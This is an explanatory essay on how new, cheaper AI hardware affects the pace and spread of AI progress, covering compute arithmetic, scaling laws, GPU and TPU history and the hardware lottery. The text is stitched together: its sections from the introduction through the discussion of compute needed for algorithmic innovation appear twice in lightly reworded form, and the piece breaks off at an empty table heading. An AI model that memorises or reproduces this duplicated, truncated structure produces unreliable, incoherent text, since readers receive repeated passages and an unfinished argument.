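# How new computing hardware affects the pace of AI progress

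## How a better chip could change the pace of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on computer chips, and developers have made them more capable largely by using more computation. When a new chip does that computation more cheaply, a developer can train a larger model for the same money, and people with smaller budgets can train or run models they could not afford before. Most of this work happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for drawing computer graphics, and on rivals such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Engineers are also developing very different chips, such as photonic chips, which use light to carry data or perform part of a calculation. Vendors often sum up a new chip as a multiple of today's speed or value for money. It takes several steps to get from that multiple to a date when AI can do something new, and the multiple can shrink or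 grow at each step.

### Compute and its price

A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with text. In training, the developer feeds text to the model and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Inference means using the finished model. When a user sends a question, the chip runs the model once for each token of the answer.

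Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training or running a model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule for estimating compute. Running the model on one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about 6, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly another 4. So training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 38 years for this, and a thousand such chips would need two weeks. In practice it would take longer, because chips spend some of their time waiting for data or for each other. A 1,000-token answer from the same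 model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or a fifth of a second on one chip. That is a tiny fraction of the training compute, but a popular service generates billions of such answers.

A chip can calculate faster if it represents each number with fewer bits, or binary digits, because shorter, less precise numbers need less circuitry and memory. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. If an advertisement compares a new chip's 4-bit speed with an old chip's 16-bit speed, about a factor of four comes from the shorter numbers alone, and a buyer whose model needs 16 bits gets none of that gain.

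Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys. Energy efficiency is the number of operations per unit of energy, which vendors often quote in trillions of operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). An energy-efficient chip may still be expensive to make. Energy efficiency matters most where electricity is scarce. A leading AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, so a 100-megawatt site can power at most 100,000 of them, whatever their price. Only more efficient chips can get more compute out of that site.

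Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a model reaches with a given amount of compute, and it rises when researchers find better designs and training methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines it with hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, to get compute efficiency, the model performance a dollar buys. In one of the paper's examples, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from over 1,000 dollars in 2017 to about 5 dollars in 2021 because both hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency improved. A related measure, effective compute, multiplies the number of operations by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date, so ten times the operations with algorithms three times as efficient makes thirty times the effective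 compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute as the main input to AI progress.

### What ten times the compute does to a model

Developers measure a language model's basic performance by its loss, which is lower when the model gave higher probability to the token that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. This regularity is a scaling law. When the developer has plenty of data and picks the best model size for the budget, it has the form

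$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a constant that comes out of the fit. Multiply *C* by ten and the loss is multiplied by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Ten times the compute, in other words, lowers the loss by 11 percent. A hundred times lowers it by 21 percent, and halving it takes about a million times.

Small changes in the loss mean more than they seem to, because the loss is a logarithm. At a loss of 3.0, a model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Cutting the loss by 11 percent, to 2.67, reduces that number to between 14 and 15.

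The exponent of 0.05 is an illustration, not a fixed constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) notes that later researchers found errors in the exponents from 2020, which came partly from the small size of the models. Many newer versions of the law also include a floor, a loss that no amount of compute can remove because text is never fully predictable. If 1.9 of the 3.0 in the example were floor, the same exponent would apply only to the remaining 1.1, and ten times the compute would lower the total by just 4 percent. Fitting the law with a floor also changes the exponent, so an exponent from one kind of fit should not be used in the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local descriptions of the data, since different experimental conditions give different slopes.

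### From the chip to a capability

The path from a vendor's announcement to something a person can use has five points on it:

- the advertised gain, usually a ratio of peak speeds per dollar;
- the delivered gain, the ratio on a real training run or a real service;
- the compute bought, which depends on budgets and on how many chips the factories can make;
- model performance, such as the loss;
- useful capability, meaning the problems the model can solve in the real world.

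The advertised and delivered gains differ because a chip is idle part of the time. Epoch AI bases its price-performance figures on the peak speeds in specification sheets, and warns that the real value on a given job can differ substantially, depending on software, memory and the connections between chips. The amount of compute a developer buys can also grow by more or less than the delivered gain. A developer who gets four times as much compute per dollar may double the budget, or may keep the old model and spend less.

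The step from performance to capability is the least predictable. Pilz and colleagues note that performance improves continuously while capabilities may appear abruptly. Loss also misses much of what makes a current model useful, because it measures the result of pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A Japanese summary of the article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives some of its figures. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude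 Sonnet model had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

So nobody can look up how much more capable a model becomes when its loss falls by 11 percent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead relates compute directly to capability, which it measures by a model's "time horizon". This is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In two families of models whose developers varied the compute and kept the algorithms nearly fixed, multiplying compute by a given factor always lengthened the time horizon by roughly the same factor. Two families are limited evidence, and the effect seemed to weaken somewhat among the largest models.

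### How better chips lead to better algorithms

In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Miles Brundage (2015) argues that a better chip does more than make existing methods cheaper to use. He describes four connections between hardware and software. First, faster hardware lets the same algorithm perform better, since researchers can train bigger networks on more data in a reasonable time. Second, software that splits work among many machines lets researchers use more hardware at once. Third, better hardware and better software can each make a given task run faster. Fourth, faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, of more kinds, in the same time, so they find better algorithms sooner.

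The argument about experiments has the largest consequences, because a chip that speeds up research would raise both factors in effective compute. Brundage offered it as a building block for future models and did not measure it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the runs that produced released models made up about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. The shares were about 12 percent for Z.ai and 23 percent for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research, so cheaper compute affects much of what these companies do before a final run begins.

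But many good ideas needed very little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models and estimated how much compute the original experiments used. About half of the innovations needed no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thirty-thousandth of the training run in the example above. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failures and much of the later testing at scale, so the true total was higher. Even so, I would not expect ten times the compute to produce anywhere near ten times as many ideas.

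## How a better chip could change the pace of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on computer chips, and developers have made the models more capable largely by using more computation. When a new chip computes more cheaply, a developer can train a larger model for the same money, and people with smaller budgets can train or run models they could not afford before. Most of this work happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for computer graphics, and on rivals such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Engineers are also working on photonic chips, which use light to carry data or perform part of a calculation. Vendors often summarize a new chip's advantage as a single multiple of today's speed or value for money. Using that number to estimate when AI will be able to do something new takes several steps, and the gain can shrink or grow at each step.

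### Compute and its price

A language model consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with a piece of text. In training, the developer feeds the model text and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Inference means using the finished model. When a user sends a question, the chip runs the model once for every token of the answer.

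Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip performs each second. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule for estimating compute. Running a model on one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about 6, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes another 4. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At full speed, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 38 years for this, and a thousand such chips would need two weeks. Real training runs take longer because chips sit idle until data or results from other chips arrive. A 1,000-token answer from the same model takes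 about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or a fifth of a second on one chip at full speed. This is far less compute than training takes, but a popular service produces billions of answers.

A chip runs faster when it stores numbers less precisely, using fewer bits (binary digits) for each. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. If a vendor advertises a new chip by comparing its 4-bit speed with an old chip's 16-bit speed, about a factor of four comes from the shorter numbers alone, and a buyer whose model needs 16 bits gets none of that gain.

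Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys. Energy efficiency is the number of operations per unit of energy, which vendors often quote in trillions of operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). An energy-efficient chip may still have poor price-performance because it is expensive to make. A leading AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, so a site with 100 megawatts can power at most about 100,000 of them, whatever they cost, and only more efficient chips can get more compute out of that site.

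Software efficiency, called algorithmic efficiency, is the performance a model reaches with a given amount of compute. It rises when researchers find better designs and training methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines it with hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, to get compute efficiency, the model performance a dollar buys. In one of the paper's examples, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and only 5 dollars in 2021. A related measure, effective compute, multiplies the number of operations by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. For example, ten times the operations with algorithms three times as efficient gives thirty times the effective compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation,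 uses effective compute as the core input to AI progress.

### What ten times the compute does to a model

Developers measure a language model's basic performance by its loss, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. This regularity is a scaling law. When the developer has plenty of data and picks the best model size for the budget, it has the form

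$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a constant that comes out of the fit. Multiply *C* by ten and the loss shrinks to 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, of its old value. Ten times the compute, in other words, lowers the loss by 11 percent. A hundred times lowers it by 21 percent, and halving it takes about a million times.

An 11 percent cut in the loss matters more than it seems to, because the loss is a logarithm. At a loss of 3.0, a model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The cut brings the loss to 2.67 and the number of equally likely tokens to between 14 and 15.

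The exponent of 0.05 is only an illustration. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that later researchers found errors in the exponents from 2020, caused partly by the small size of the models. Other versions of the law include a floor, a loss that no amount of compute can remove. If 1.9 of the 3.0 in the example were floor, the same exponent would apply only to the remaining 1.1, and ten times the compute would lower the total by just 4 percent. Fitting a law with a floor also changes the exponent, so an exponent from one version should not be used in the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local descriptions of data because different experimental conditions give different slopes.

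### From the chip to a capability

The path from a vendor's announcement to something a person can use has five points on it:

- the advertised gain, usually a ratio of peak speeds per dollar;
- the delivered gain, the ratio on a real training run or a real service;
- the compute bought, which depends on budgets and on how many chips the factories can make;
- model performance, such as the loss;
- useful capability, meaning the problems the model can solve in the real world.

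The advertised and delivered gains differ because a chip is idle part of the time. Epoch AI bases its price-performance figures on the peak speeds in specification sheets, and warns that the value on a given job can differ substantially, depending on software, memory and the connections between chips. How much compute a developer buys also depends on its budget. A developer that gets four times as much compute for each dollar may double its budget, or may keep the old model and spend less.

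The step from performance to capability is the least automatic. Pilz and colleagues note that performance improves continuously while capabilities may emerge abruptly. Loss also misses much of what makes a current model useful, because it measures the result of pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper, is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A Japanese summary of the article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives some of its figures. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude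 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

So nobody can look up how much more capable an 11 percent lower loss makes a model. An alternative is to relate compute to capability directly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does this using the "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI system completes with 50 percent reliability. It examines two families of models whose makers varied the compute and kept the algorithms nearly fixed. Each multiplication of compute lengthened the time horizon by roughly the same factor. Two families are limited evidence, and the effect seemed to level off somewhat among the largest models.

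### How better chips lead to better algorithms

A cheaper chip may also change the algorithms themselves. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, describes four connections between hardware and software:

- Faster hardware lets the same algorithm reach a higher level, since researchers can train bigger networks on more data in a reasonable time.
- Software that splits work among many machines lets researchers use more hardware at once.
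- Better hardware and better software can each make a given task run faster.
- Faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, of more kinds, in the same time, so that they find better algorithms sooner.

The effect on experiments has the largest consequences, because a chip that speeds up research raises both factors in effective compute. Brundage proposed this effect as a building block for future models and did not measure it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the training runs behind released models made up about 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The shares were about 12 and 23 percent for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research, all of which would cost less with a cheaper chip.

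But many good ideas needed very little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the original experiments used. About half would have needed no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thirty-thousandth of the compute for the training run in the example above. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failures and much of the later testing at scale, so the true total was higher. Even so, a tenfold increase in compute is unlikely to produce ten times as many ideas.

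A better chip may not allow more of the experiments that matter. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a model in which researchers learn mainly from experiments close in size to the largest training runs. If a cheap chip makes both the final run and the research budget ten times larger, the company can run only as many of those experiments as before.

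However, scale affects how useful an idea is once someone has it. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss. Cheaper chips can therefore increase the benefit of algorithms that researchers already know.

### A jump or a faster climb

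A level shift is a one-time jump in compute per dollar, after which growth continues at its old rate. A rate change is a lasting increase in the growth rate. Suppose compute per dollar doubles every two years, a 32-fold rise in a decade. One extra doubling makes that 64-fold and puts progress permanently two years ahead of the old path. If the doubling time drops to one year, compute per dollar rises 1,024-fold in a decade, and the lead is ten years and still growing. A new kind of chip produces a rate change only if its successors keep improving faster than ordinary chips would have.

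*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses figures from OpenAI to show that the company's loss on a fixed set of its own code fell about seven times faster after early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The acceleration could be due to chips, spending or algorithms, and the loss figures alone don't identify the cause.

One might think that the extra experiments would turn a jump into a faster climb. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues they do not. It describes algorithmic progress by

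$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *E* is the compute for experiments, *λ* is the strength with which experiments help, and *β* reflects how much harder new ideas become to find. If *E* jumps tenfold and then resumes its old growth, *A* grows faster for a while and settles on a path 10^(λ/β) times higher than before, with the old growth rate. With λ/β at one half, an invented value, algorithms end up 3.2 times as efficient, and the tenfold gain in compute becomes a 32-fold gain in effective compute. That is a bigger jump, but still a jump. The model assumes that compute and not labour holds research back, which rules out AI researchers improving their own software in an ever faster loop. If such a loop is possible, a single jump could have lasting effects on growth.

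### Sooner, or in different hands

A new chip speeds up AI if some capability arrives earlier than it would have with only the usual improvement in ordinary chips. It redistributes AI if it changes who has a capability.

A better chip could both bring new AI capabilities sooner and give more developers access to existing ones. Suppose a leading company can afford 100 units of compute and a university can afford 10, while a known capability takes 100 units and a new one takes 1,000. If a new chip gives both of them ten times as much compute per dollar, the company can reach the new capability and the university can reach the one that only the company had. Pilz and colleagues call these the performance effect and the access effect. The size of each effect depends on who gets the chip and what it can do. If the company buys the whole supply, the new capability still comes sooner, but the university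 gains nothing. A chip that helps only with inference on small models might spread existing capabilities widely but do little to advance the leading companies.

### The example chip

An invented chip makes the arithmetic concrete. Its maker advertises ten times today's operations per dollar and plans to ship it in three years. At face value, a developer who spent the same money on training would get ten times the compute and, with an exponent of 0.05, an 11 percent lower loss. To say what the chip would really do, a forecaster has to work through these questions:

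1. What happened to AI when GPUs and specialised chips made compute cheaper in the past?
2. What will ordinary chips offer by the time this one ships? Their performance per dollar has lately grown by 49 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.
3. How much of the tenfold gain survives on a real workload, and what changes if the chip computes with light?
4. How many months earlier would a given capability arrive?
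5. Would buyers spend more or less on compute, and could factories make enough of the chips?
6. Who would get the chips, and who would benefit from the models?
7. How sure can the forecaster be, and which later observations would prove the forecast wrong?

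## What GPUs and specialised AI chips did to AI progress

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. For a much cheaper AI chip, that set is small. Researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs around 2005, and the practice was common by 2010. Google put its first TPU, a chip built only for neural networks, into service in 2015. GPUs and TPUs both made some calculations tens of times faster. It is harder to say how much sooner AI advanced as a result, because data, algorithms and budgets changed in the same years.

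### Why graphics chips suited neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, which make up most of the network's parameters, then adds the products and passes on a result. Doing this for a whole layer and a batch of images amounts to multiplying two matrices, or large tables of numbers. That takes millions of small multiplications, most of which can happen at the same time. An ordinary computer's central processor (CPU) is poorly suited to this because it has only a few powerful cores, and much of its circuitry handles control and temporary storage. GPUs were designed to draw pictures, which also requires doing the same arithmetic at many points, so their designers used hundreds of small cores. Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280, the card used in two of the experiments below, had 240.

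These cores were hard to use until 2007 because programmers had to translate every calculation into graphical operations (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, 2010). A few groups did so for neural networks in 2005 and 2006 and got modest speed-ups. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program the GPU in a language much like the widely used C.

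Even with CUDA, moving data to and from the graphics card could take much longer than the calculation itself. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, timed the multiplication of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices. It took about 20 milliseconds, 99.5 percent of which was taken up by moving numbers between the computer's memory and the card's. To limit this delay, they kept the network's parameters on the card throughout training and sent the images over in large batches.

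### From faster training to better results

Raina and colleagues found that a GTX 280 GPU was 5 to 73 times faster than a dual-core CPU, depending on the model, when the data was already on the card. They trained restricted Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network that learns patterns from unlabelled images. The GPU was 13 times faster on the smallest network and 73 times faster on one of the largest, which had 45 million parameters. Training that larger network on a million examples took 29 minutes on the GPU and almost 35 hours on the CPU. The speed-up fell to about 10 times when each unit was connected to only a small patch of the image, because the work then consisted of many small multiplications. For sparse coding, a method that describes each image with a few building blocks, the GPU was 5 to 15 times faster.

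The speedup made much larger models practical. Published networks of this type had about 2 to 4 million parameters. Raina and colleagues could train one with 100 million parameters on the GPU in around a day instead of several weeks.

Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland then tested whether a bigger network would do better. They used MNIST, a standard test with 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Researchers had been moving towards more complicated methods on MNIST, but they went back to a plain network, made it large, and trained it with back-propagation, a decades-old procedure for working out how to adjust the weights. A GTX 280 ran the training about 40 times faster than the CPU. The best network, with 12 million weights, took just under five days to train, so it would have taken about six months on the CPU.

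That network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The previous best published result was 39, so the gain was tiny. It was more surprising that a plain network won at all, since one from 2003 had misread 70. A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, combined several such networks and reduced the errors to 31. The GPU was only part of the reason for these results, because the group also distorted the training images slightly on every pass, which gave the network an almost endless supply of new examples.

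In September 2012 the same approach won a much harder contest, to recognise objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The winner, AlexNet, came from the University of Toronto. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. It trained on 1.2 million of the images for five to six days, using two Nvidia GTX 580 cards. The cards' memory and the time the researchers were willing to spend on training limited the network's size, and they expected better results simply from faster GPUs.

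Google had meanwhile trained an even larger network without GPUs, using its DistBelief system to spread the work over 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores. The network had over a billion parameters, and some of its units came to respond to faces even though the training images were unlabelled. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Coates, Huval and colleagues repeated some of these experiments in a couple of days on three machines with four GPUs each. Their best unit distinguished faces from other images with 88 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for guessing.

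The chips account for only part of the reduction from a thousand machines to three. If Google's run took three days, Epoch AI's estimate of its compute, 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, implies about 0.14 billion operations per second for each core. A CPU core of that time could do several billion, so most of the cluster's capacity probably went unused. Coates and colleagues worked hard to avoid such waste. They linked their machines with InfiniBand, a very fast network, because sending a gigabyte of parameters over ordinary Ethernet would have taken at least eight seconds, while the GPU needed only milliseconds to process an image. Their first program reached only 300 billion operations per second on GPUs capable of more than a trillion, so they rearranged the neural network's computation into large, dense matrix multiplications.

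Coates and colleagues then trained a network six times as large, with 11 billion parameters, on 16 machines. It recognised faces, bodies and cats less well than the smaller one. They had far more compute than earlier researchers but no network design that could make good use of it.

### The first TPU

By this time deep learning had commercial users, and their needs began to influence which chips companies built. Google had discussed specialised chips since 2006 but decided against them, because the few programs that could have used one ran almost for free on spare capacity in its data centres. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that this changed in 2013, when Google projected that it would have to double its data centres to recognise people's speech if they used voice search for three minutes a day. The company set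 a target of ten times the cost-performance of GPUs, and designed, built and installed the TPU in 15 months.

The first TPU was for inference only, and Google kept buying GPUs for training. Its core was a grid of 65,536 small multipliers for 8-bit numbers. Jouppi and colleagues tested it on six programs that represented 95 percent of Google's inference work. These included parts of its search ranking and translation services, and AlphaGo, which had beaten a human champion at the board game Go. On average the TPU was 15 to 30 times faster than the CPUs and GPUs of its day, and did about 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. Four of the six programs spent much of their time waiting for data from memory. With the GPU's faster memory, the TPU would have been 30 to 50 times faster than those CPUs and GPUs.

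In the same tests, Nvidia's K80 GPU was only slightly faster than a CPU. Google could not collect requests into the large batches that keep a GPU busy, because users were waiting for answers. GPUs that had been 40 or 70 times faster at training therefore had little advantage in this kind of inference.

The first TPU helped the most advanced models less than you might expect from its speed, because Google still trained them on GPUs. It mostly made existing kinds of AI cheap enough to offer to very many people.

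### The faster growth in training compute after 2010

If GPUs changed the pace of AI progress, the compute used to train new models should reflect it. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) compiles training compute estimates for 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The pre-2010 estimate is based on only 19 systems. After 2010, training compute doubled about every six months, with a range of four to nine months. Starting the fast period in 2012 instead makes little difference. A 2018 OpenAI analysis found a doubling time of 3.4 months, but it covered 15 systems and mixed ordinary models with a few that used exceptionally large amounts of compute.

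A single switch to a chip 40 times faster gives a one-time increase in compute, so it cannot explain twelve years of fast growth. At the pace since 2010, compute grows 40-fold in two and a half years. A rough calculation of how much growth the switch leaves unexplained uses the main estimates of Sevilla and colleagues for ordinary-sized models, in which compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010 and every 5.7 months after, and the 40-fold speed-up that Cireşan and colleagues measured.

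| Part of the growth, 2010 to 2022 | Doublings | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| The old trend, had it continued | 6.8 | 108 |
| One switch from CPU to GPU | 5.3 | 40 |
| Everything else | 13.2 | 9,300 |
| Total | 25.3 | 40 million |

About half of the doublings fall under "everything else", which includes larger budgets, more chips per training run, longer runs, lower-precision arithmetic and any improvement in GPUs beyond the old trend. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending and a smaller part to hardware. The split in the table is uncertain. With a doubling time of nine months, the slow end of the range, only about four doublings would be left for "everything else". The 40-fold figure also compares speeds, not operations per dollar, and some researchers had switched to GPUs before 2010.

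Sevilla and colleagues found no sudden jump in training compute around 2010. This is weak evidence against a large GPU effect, because research groups switched in different years and model sizes varied enormously. Among the models that Epoch AI lists for June and July 2012 alone, the largest used 140 times as much compute as the smallest, and that spread could easily hide a 40-fold step. Compute did jump visibly in late 2015, when companies began to train some models, starting with AlphaGo, with 10 to 100 times the compute of ordinary ones. Sevilla and colleagues think larger budgets explain this jump. They cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, and $4.6 million for the language model GPT-3.

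But the spending may be partly due to the chips. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that there was a "compute overhang" from 2010 to 2018, meaning AI experiments were small compared with the compute already available. Once developers saw that deep networks improved with size, they could expand quickly by buying more GPUs. Beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, and growth among the largest models did slow around 2018. If this is right, a one-time gain in hardware helped start a long rise in spending, because developers learned from cheap experiments that larger networks were worth paying for.

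### Would CPU clusters have done the same a few years later?

Google's 16,000-core CPU run is the best evidence on what would have happened without GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that it used 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and AlexNet 4.7 × 10¹⁷, and the two appeared within three months of each other in 2012. By January 2013 Google had published a DistBelief language model trained with more than five times AlexNet's compute. A rich company could therefore have trained a network of AlexNet's size on CPUs in 2012. Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a 2012 blog post by a Google employee, says the CPU run went well beyond earlier results "just by throwing more computation at the problem".

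Progress also depended on ideas, though. Google's network learned from unlabelled images and had a different design, which Coates and colleagues later enlarged without improving it. The results that changed researchers' minds came largely from university groups, which had no thousand-machine clusters. At a ratio of 40 to 1, training AlexNet once would have taken 13 to 16 months on a single CPU, and researchers need many attempts to find a design that works.

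A university group might have waited for CPUs to improve instead. Cireşan and colleagues write that computing power per euro had been growing 100-fold to 1,000-fold each decade. A 40-fold gain would take five to eight years at those rates, or almost eleven with a doubling every two years. These estimates may be optimistic, since Raina and colleagues noted that power limits had begun to restrict the clock speed of single CPUs. A group could have shortened the wait with a modest cluster if it solved the communication problem, as Google had at least partly done.

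Without GPUs, CPU clusters would probably have produced deep learning's main results, perhaps only a few years later and most likely inside a handful of large companies. University groups could have been delayed by most of a decade. GPUs greatly widened access by letting people with a few thousand dollars do work that otherwise required a data centre. In this case, wider access also seems to have brought new capabilities sooner, because some of the people who gained access had better ideas than those who already had it.

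### The hardware lottery

New chips can make a given method faster, and *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that available hardware also influences which methods researchers pursue. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits existing machines and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. By her account, researchers invented back-propagation in 1963, reinvented it twice, and had combined it with convolutional networks by 1989. Neural networks were not widely accepted until around three decades after most of their components had been invented. Hooker blames CPUs, which could not feed data to large matrix multiplications fast enough. At the time, most AI researchers worked on systems of logical rules, using languages such as LISP and Prolog. Some specialised machines of the 1980s, such as the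 Connection Machine, were also built for logic programs. A few teams did make chips for neural networks, including an analog one in 1991, but without a consumer market they could not afford to keep improving them. The video game market paid for the development of GPUs, and Hooker calls their usefulness for neural networks a "fluke".

She thinks newer chips make the problem worse. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, which work best on large matrix multiplications. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about text diffusion models, a rival to the transformer that may lack efficient hardware. But it also says that researchers make faster progress when they concentrate on methods that existing chips run well.

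Hooker admits that her thesis is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. The timing also suggests that the breakthrough needed more than GPUs. Sevilla and colleagues list neural networks at least as large as AlexNet from the early 2000s, and networks trained on GPUs at least six years before AlexNet. If the chip had been the only obstacle, the breakthrough should have come sooner. In the meantime, Nvidia released CUDA, which made GPUs easier to program, and researchers assembled the large set of labelled photographs that AlexNet learned from. The 11-billion-parameter network shows how little extra compute can do without a suitable algorithm. After 2015, the largest models also needed budgets that no university had.

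Researchers also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges them to write algorithms for chips that do not exist yet, partly to create a market for those chips. Demand clearly came first for the TPU, which Google built for neural networks that were already successful. Because AI also shaped the chips, it is difficult to isolate their effect on AI progress after 2013.

The chips were still important. Epoch AI estimates that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 came from larger scale, which would have been far more expensive on CPUs. But scaling up requires money as well as good chips, so that share doesn't measure what GPUs contributed.

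The lottery argument means that forecasters can misjudge a chip's eventual effect if they go by its speed on today's favourite method. In 2005, researchers working on MNIST increasingly favoured support vector machines, a different kind of classifier. Someone who judged GPUs by how much they helped support vector machines would have missed the chips' main effect, which was to revive a method most people had given up on. Forecasters can just as easily overestimate a chip, because an advantage like the example chip's tenfold one might hold for one kind of model and vanish if researchers move to another.

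### How long the effect took

The lag between usable hardware and a visible effect depends on where one starts and stops the clock.

| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
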